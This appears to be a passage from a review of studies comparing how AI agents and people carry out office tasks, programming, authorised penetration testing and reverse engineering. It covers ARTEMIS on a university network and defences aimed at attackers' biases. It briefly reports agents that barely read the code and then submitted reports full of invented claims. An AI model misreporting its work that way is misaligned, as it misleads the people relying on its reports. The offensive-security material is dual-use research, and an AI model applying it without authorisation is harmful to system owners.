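Wang and colleagues found that agents took 88.3% less time and 96.4% fewer actions than people on tasks that both completed successfully. The time difference is probably real, but the difference in actions is hard to interpret because an agent can enter a whole file in one action, while a person's typing appears as many short phrases.

Other studies, by contrast, found that agents working through the screen often needed more steps and more time than people. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) compared sixteen agents with sequences of steps that people had worked out, and found that even the leading agents took several times more steps than necessary. In *ComponentBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash completed 95.2% of a set of interface tasks, but only 56.1% within the number of steps a person needed. Even the fastest combination of model and interface took 3.7 times as long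 as people.

The studies used different agents and tasks, so they don't directly contradict one another. The most likely explanation is that agents save time by writing programs and lose it when they have to click. If so, the number of steps is better evidence of whether an agent wrote programs or clicked than of how human-like its thinking is.

### Software developers and coding agents

Few studies directly compare how people and agents program, though programming should be a good test because both write code with many of the same tools. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a systematic account of where a model's repairs differ from human debugging.

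Separate studies of people and agents offer some clues. *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* (2026) found that nearly all the developers it observed combined reading code with running it. One developer fixed a bug that seemed very simple right after reading the function, without running the code. In *IDE-Bench* (2026), the agents' next step after editing a file was to go back to reading 55.9% of the time and to run a command only 8.0% of the time.

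The figures don't show that agents run code less than people do. The 8.0% covers only the first action after an edit, so it leaves out cases where an agent rereads its edit and then runs a test. The two studies also used different tasks. To compare the groups, researchers would need to give both the same bugs and count the same actions.

*An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (2026) compared recordings of real developers' work in a code editor with recordings of the same kind that a language model had made up. In one example, the real developer browsed, revisited files and undid an edit, while the invented developer went straight from start to finish. This is evidence about how models portray developers, so it doesn't show how coding agents work. An agent fixing a bug may well go back and revise its approach, because its tests can fail.

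*Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison, based on finished work. It covers 6,582 pull requests that people made with coding agents and 3,122 that people made alone. A pull request is a proposed change to shared software that others review before accepting. The two groups were about equally likely to include tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works. But when a request changed both code and tests, people working with agents were more likely to add new tests, while people working alone tended to modify existing ones.

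The odds of adding new tests were 1.79 times as high for people working with agents as for people working alone. If people working alone added them in half of such pull requests, people working with agents would do so in about 64%. The groups therefore differ in how they test software, and counting the requests that include tests would miss this difference. But a pull request shows only what somebody submitted, so it wouldn't show whether a developer had written several new tests and deleted them before submitting.

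The groups may also overlap. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, defines human-authored requests as those with no detectable trace of a coding agent. If some of those developers used an agent without leaving a trace, the true difference between working with and without agents could be larger than the measured one.

*VERDI* (2026), which studied the most recent agents, gave human experts and coding agents 27 projects to repair world models, AI models that predict how an environment will change. The experts completed 19 projects, and Claude Code running Claude Fable 5 also completed 19. But the experts tried an average of 7.4 possible repairs before an automatic checker confirmed one, compared with 4.9 for Claude Code.

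The outcomes match only in the number of projects completed, and the experts' final results were better, so this is not a clear case of the same outcome reached by a different process. The experts may have needed more attempts because they chose worse repairs at first, or because they were trying more ambitious ones. To tell which, we would need recordings of what they tried and in what order, not just a count of attempts.

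## Security testing by people and agents

Organisations give penetration testers permission to attack their computer systems and report the weaknesses they find, so that the organisations can fix them before criminals find them. Nobody tells the testers where the weaknesses are or how many there are, so they have to decide where to look and when to move on. People and agents could easily make these decisions differently.

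### A contest on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the most realistic comparison so far. Ten professionals and several AI agents tested the same live network of about 8,000 machines at a large research university. The professionals each worked for about ten hours while software recorded their screens, commands and notes about what they were trying to do. A researcher watched the agents the whole time and could stop them. The university fixed the weaknesses before the study came out.

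The researchers also built a new scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model works through a list of tasks and hands them to sub-agents, each with instructions written for its task. A separate component tries to reproduce each weakness before ARTEMIS reports it. One version used GPT-5 throughout. The other switched between several models as supervisor and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents.

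Each valid finding earned points for how hard it was to detect, how hard it was to exploit, and how severe it was:

points = detection difficulty + exploitation difficulty + severity

Detection and exploitation difficulty each ranged from 1 to 10 points, and severity ranged from 1 to 8. If a tester confirmed a weakness without exploiting it, the researchers subtracted a fifth of the exploitation difficulty instead of adding the full amount. For example, a weakness with a detection difficulty of 4, an exploitation difficulty of 6 and a severity of 5 would earn 15 points if the tester exploited it and 7.8 if the tester only confirmed it.

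| Tester | Findings | Valid | Difficulty points | Severity points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional 1 | 13 | 100% | 67.4 | 44 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS (several models) | 11 | 82% | 41.2 | 54 | 95.2 |
| Professional 2 | 8 | 100% | 45.0 | 45 | 90.0 |
| Professional 4 | 13 | 100% | 21.8 | 64 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS (GPT-5) | 11 | 55% | 24.2 | 29 | 53.2 |

The version of ARTEMIS with several models came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The GPT-5 version came seventh, ahead of five of them. Both versions made more false reports than the professionals, who submitted 71 findings, 69 of which were valid.

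The ranking is fragile because each version of ARTEMIS had only one scored run. Second and fourth place were less than ten points apart, so one more good finding could have changed the order. Similar totals can also come from quite different work. Professionals 2 and 4 finished within five points of each other, but Professional 4 got three-quarters of their points from severity, while Professional 2 got half from severity and half from difficulty.

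### Did ARTEMIS work like a person?

Lin and colleagues describe the workflows of ARTEMIS and the professionals as similar. Both surveyed the network, chose a target, probed it, exploited what they found, and started again. But the researchers noticed several differences within this cycle.

ARTEMIS could follow several leads at once because it immediately sent a sub-agent to investigate when a survey turned up something promising. At its busiest, it had eight sub-agents working in parallel. The human testers had to put leads aside, and Professional 2 noted one machine to investigate later but never went back to it, although other participants reported a weakness there.

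ARTEMIS tended to report a weakness and move on, while the best professionals were more likely to use it to get further into the network. On one system, ARTEMIS reported some minor problems and missed a critical weakness that 80% of the professionals found.

Some of this difference may come from the instructions. The agents had instructions to find, exploit and log all the weaknesses they could. The professionals had instructions to work as they normally would, focus on what a client would value most, and prioritize severe weaknesses. A person given the agents' prompt might also have reported the minor problems and moved on.

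The interface also affected what the testers found. The critical weakness that ARTEMIS missed involved a graphical display, which it struggled to use. ARTEMIS also reported some failed logins as successful. The server had returned a code that usually means success but sent ARTEMIS back to the login page, which a person would have seen straight away. Working through text sometimes helped, though. The professionals gave up on one old machine because their browsers would not open its page, while both versions of ARTEMIS reached it through text commands and found a serious weakness.

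The claim that ARTEMIS and the professionals had similar workflows rests on the researchers' observations. They did not calculate how many steps the two shared, although the studies of office work did make this kind of calculation. Their description is also so broad that almost any competent tester would fit it, because a tester has to find a weakness before exploiting it. A more detailed comparison might give a very different result. In *TerminalWorld* (2026), agents that succeeded at command-line tasks shared a median of only 21.4% of their commands with a person's recording of the same task.

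Even a low score might not set ARTEMIS apart from the professionals, because they also differed from one another. Most of them found the same two weaknesses, but most of the other weaknesses were each found by only one or two people. Some worked through a structured sequence and kept careful notes, while others jumped between opportunities.

The familiar order of work may also come from the scaffold. People designed ARTEMIS to list tasks, assign them, check the results and write a report, much as the head of a human team might. GPT-5 scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS but only 38.6 and 19.4 in two simpler scaffolds. The simpler agents mostly reported weaknesses that an automatic scan would find, and one stopped after less than twenty minutes.

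The ARTEMIS scaffold did not seem to give GPT-5 more knowledge of security. On a standard set of self-contained security puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in a simpler scaffold, a difference that the researchers attribute to chance. ARTEMIS probably helped by keeping the work organised over many hours, so a resemblance to human workflows is evidence about the scaffold's designers at least as much as about the model.

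The researchers compared a run of ARTEMIS with the work of Professional 2, a human tester, found the two approaches remarkably similar, and used the comparison to design a second version of the scaffold. It isn't clear whether the scored runs used that version. If they did, some of their similarity to human testers' work would be there because the researchers had built it in.

### Recognising a weakness and exploiting it

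An agent might miss a weakness because it doesn't recognise the signs, or because it recognises them but can't exploit the weakness. To find out which was the main problem, Lin and colleagues chose four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. They had the GPT-5 version look for each one with five levels of hint, from a detailed description to just which machine to examine.

ARTEMIS found all four weaknesses at least once. It succeeded in seven of the twelve trials with the three most detailed levels of hint, but in only one of the eight with the other two levels. The researchers concluded that it had more trouble recognising weaknesses than exploiting them.

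The results fit this explanation, but each combination of weakness and hint had only one trial. ARTEMIS found one weakness when it knew only which machine to examine but missed it with the most detailed hint, so luck played a part. A detailed hint might also make a weakness easier to exploit.

People also fail to recognise weaknesses. Most of the professionals missed most of the weaknesses their colleagues found. They would probably have found many of these if the researchers had given them the same hints as ARTEMIS. The trials help explain why ARTEMIS missed weaknesses, but they can't show that it missed them for different reasons than people did.

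### Equal understanding by different routes

A later study compares people and agents much more precisely on a related job, reverse engineering, which means working out what a finished program does without its source code. Security analysts do this to understand malicious software, for example. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two small programs that 48 people had already analysed in an earlier study. Both the people and the models could read and search the programs but not run them.

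The researchers used GPT-5.1 to score each solver's written account of a program by whether it covered seven key points. GPT-5.1 agreed with the consensus of three human annotators on 94.5% of a sample of 200 judgements. For each program, the comparison group was the ten people with the highest scores relative to the time they took.

GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 did about as well as these people. For each model, a statistical test ruled out an average score more than one point below the people's. The models took about 11 minutes per program, while people took 75 minutes on the first program and 47 on the second.

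A program consists of *functions*, blocks of code that do particular jobs and can call one another. The researchers recorded the order in which each solver viewed the functions. They counted a move between two functions as a *jump* if neither called the other and they were at different depths, meaning different numbers of calls from the program's starting point. The understanding scores in the table are averages, and the other figures are medians.

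| Measure | First program: agents | First program: people | Second program: agents | Second program: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, out of 7 | 6.6 to 6.8 | 6.7 | 6.0 to 6.2 | 5.5 |
| Functions viewed | 96.3% | 92.6% | 88.2% | 94.1% |
| Moves that were jumps | 82.1% | 6.7% | 73.9% | 31.4% |
| Views of a function already seen | 8.0% | 85.6% | 5.9% | 76.8% |

People and agents viewed similar proportions of each program, but people returned to functions they had already seen far more often. Suppose a program has ten functions. A person who follows calls between functions and keeps going back might make seventy views, sixty of them (86%) repeats. An agent that views each function once and returns to only one makes eleven views, including one repeat (9%). Doria and colleagues call the agents' strategy *greedy fetching*.

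This is good evidence that the two groups worked differently, because their scores were close, they analysed the same programs, and the researchers applied the same definitions to both. The difference remained when the researchers included everyone who had worked without AI, not just the ten best. The thirty short tasks described earlier also showed measurable differences in process between solvers with similar scores.

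It is less clear how different their reasoning was. A model that has read a function still has the text in its context, the material it can draw on when producing its next output, so it can refer to the function again without reopening it. A person who forgets a detail has to look again. The recordings include the person's second look but not the model's use of text it has already read, so they probably overstate how much less often the model reconsidered what it had seen.

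People kept track of what they had learned by renaming parts of the program and adding comments as they worked. The agents could have done the same, but the most successful ones never did. Like the maze experiment, this suggests that some of the steps people use are ways of coping with limited memory.

The agents' strategy also depended on the form in which they received the program. Doria and colleagues repeated the experiment with the source code, which is easier to understand because it keeps the original names and structure. The three best models then viewed an average of 65.0% of the functions in the first program, down from 89.0%, and 33.3% in the second, down from 73.1%. Their understanding stayed about the same. Greedy fetching is therefore partly a response to code that is hard to read. The researchers didn't test people on the source code, where the gap between agents and people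 might have been different.

The interface had an even larger effect on some weaker models. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, scored 3.2 on the first program when it had to request the code piece by piece, and 6.8 when the researchers put a readable version of the whole program in its prompt. It could evidently understand the program but had trouble gathering the code. Lin and colleagues inferred a different bottleneck for ARTEMIS, but in both cases extra information revealed an ability that the original score did not reflect.

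Of the 17 runs that scored zero, 12 barely looked at the code. They made no more than two useful requests for information and then submitted a full report of invented claims. Someone who read only the report might assume that the agent had done the analysis it described.

The two programs and their source code were public before some of the models finished training. Doria and colleagues can't rule out that the models had seen them, which could have raised their scores and perhaps made it easier to jump around the code. But the agents read most of each program, so they don't seem to have gone straight to the answer from memory.

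The strategy may also work less well on larger programs. Doria and colleagues measured whether the complete code of 4,000 real programs would fit in each model's context. Even for models that can hold at least a million tokens, between 1.9% and 39.1% of programs were too large, depending on the type of program. With these programs, an agent that normally reads everything would have to choose what to read and what to keep, and it might no longer do as well as people.

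### Defences designed around human behaviour

Some security researchers hope to protect systems by exploiting attackers' psychology. According to *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025), traditional defences assume that attackers are perfectly rational, whereas human attackers get stressed, rely on habits and make predictable mistakes. A defender who can predict these mistakes might be able to slow attackers down or detect them more easily.

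GrammaTech, a software security company, studied this idea in a research programme run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Dozens of qualified people attacked a simulated network while the researchers measured, among other things, how often they attempted a task and how long they spent on it. Fry reports in *The Cyberpsychology of Hackers* that some well-known biases did not appear as expected even in people. One was people's tendency to overvalue things they have been given. The researchers tried to use this to influence which machine participants attacked, but participants overwhelmingly stayed with the same machine with or without the attempted influence.

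Inoue and Fry (2026), in *Comparing the Cognitive Vulnerabilities of Human Pen-Testers to an LLM*, then compared human testers with an AI agent on the same kind of task. They looked at thirteen psychological effects, including the gambler's fallacy, anchoring on an initial value, and persisting with something because of effort already spent on it. They found differences in susceptibility to these effects and in success at the tasks.

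The agent seemed much more prone than people to *base rate neglect*, ignoring how common something is when judging a particular case. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 machines have a certain weakness. A warning sign appears on 9 of those 10 machines, but also on 99 of the 990 sound ones. Only 9 of the 108 machines with the sign, or about 8%, have the weakness. A tester who ignores how rare the weakness is might think a machine with the sign has a 90% chance of being weak, and waste time on sound machines.

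Fry had listed base rate neglect among the biases that looked less useful for defending against people. If the agent's result holds up, defences based on this bias might work better against agents than against people. But Inoue and Fry presented their work as a conference poster, and neither their abstract nor the company's summary gives the number of participants, the number of runs or the size of the difference. The result is therefore best treated as a lead for further research.

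GrammaTech's *Comparing the Cognitive Vulnerabilities of Human and AI Based Penetration Testers* reports that people mostly looked at what was visible on a web page and opened hidden sections only when they seemed useful. The agent read the page's entire underlying code, including the hidden sections, as soon as the page loaded. A defence that monitored which sections an attacker opened worked well against people but not against the agent.

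Another defence relied on the *hot stove effect*, people's tendency to avoid something after one bad experience with it. A harshly worded warning would appear when an attacker took a particular action, to discourage them from continuing. But the agent read the warning when the page loaded, before taking the action. It also worked much faster than people and had no sense of time, so urgency was unlikely to affect it.

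Defences like these can fail against an agent because it doesn't encounter the cue as a person would, or because it encounters the cue but reacts differently. The warning failed at least partly for the first reason. The agent never had the bad experience in the intended order, so we can't tell from the test whether it would avoid an action after one. Similarly, a measure of bias that depends on which hidden sections a tester opens can't be used on an agent that reads them all.

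Inoue and Fry conclude that defenders will have to adapt such defences or develop separate ones for people and agents. That seems sensible, though testing one agent can't show how others would behave.

### Different agents, different habits

Other descriptions of how agents test security seem to conflict. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that autonomous agents are very good at exploring quickly and broadly, but fail in ways that a little human help can fix. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead describes agents as too narrow.

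Tung and colleagues ran two agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a training network, three times each. Both surveyed the network successfully, but neither got as far as moving from one machine to another. The researchers then compared the agents' decisions at the point where they got stuck with what they thought a skilled tester would have done. They identified three differences:

- Skilled testers try something when they aren't sure whether it will work, while an agent assumed that it wouldn't and moved on.
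- Skilled testers explore widely before committing themselves, while the agents concentrated on a small part of the network.
- Skilled testers prepare for foreseeable problems, while an agent waited for the same problem to happen again and again. It lost its connection eight times across the three runs and simply re-established it each time.

No people did the task, so the researchers relied on their own experience to judge what a skilled human tester would do. They examined only the decisions where the agents got stuck, which makes the agents look less expert than they might across the whole task. Some professionals in the university study also abandoned leads or relied too much on automatic results, so real testers don't always behave like the skilled tester in this comparison.

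The two accounts may both be right about different stages of the work. An agent can survey a whole network and still pursue too few of the possibilities it finds. *CyBiasBench* (Lim, Ju and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents differ from one another in 630 sessions with five agents, using three deliberately vulnerable or outdated web applications in an isolated environment.

In 180 of the sessions, the agents could choose freely how to test the application. The researchers used the web traffic, rather than the agents' own descriptions, to sort the agents' attempts into ten types of attack. The table shows each agent's averages across 36 sessions.

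| Agent | Types of attack tried | Attempts spent on the most-used type | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.8 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 7.7 | 45.2% | 30.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7.2 | 34.5% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 4.1 | 50.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.1 | 66.6% | 31.7% |

Claude and Gemini succeeded about equally often, although Claude tried more than twice as many types of attack as Gemini, which spent two-thirds of its attempts on one type. Differences among all the agents accounted for roughly 56% of the variation in the number of types tried, but only 5% of the variation in success rates. A classifier could identify the agent from its pattern of choices 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

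The agents' habits were fairly stable when Lim and colleagues changed the prompt, for example by listing the types of attack or asking for a different kind of report. On their measure of how far two patterns of choices differ, changing the prompt had an average effect of 0.038, compared with an average difference of 0.054 between agents. The prompt's effect was therefore smaller, but not negligible. The researchers can't tell whether the habits come from the models' training or from the software around them.

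These results make it risky to draw conclusions about AI agents in general from one agent, as in the comparison of psychological effects.

In the other 450 sessions, the researchers told each agent to concentrate on a particular type of attack. Agents followed this instruction more closely when they already favoured that type (a rank correlation of 0.53). Their earlier success with it did not significantly predict how closely they followed the instruction. All five agents had lower average success rates than when they chose freely, though GLM's fell by less than one percentage point.

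Lim and colleagues compared the agents only with one another, so their results can't show whether agents have stronger habits than people. A professional tester who usually looks for one type of weakness might also return to it after a client asks for something else.
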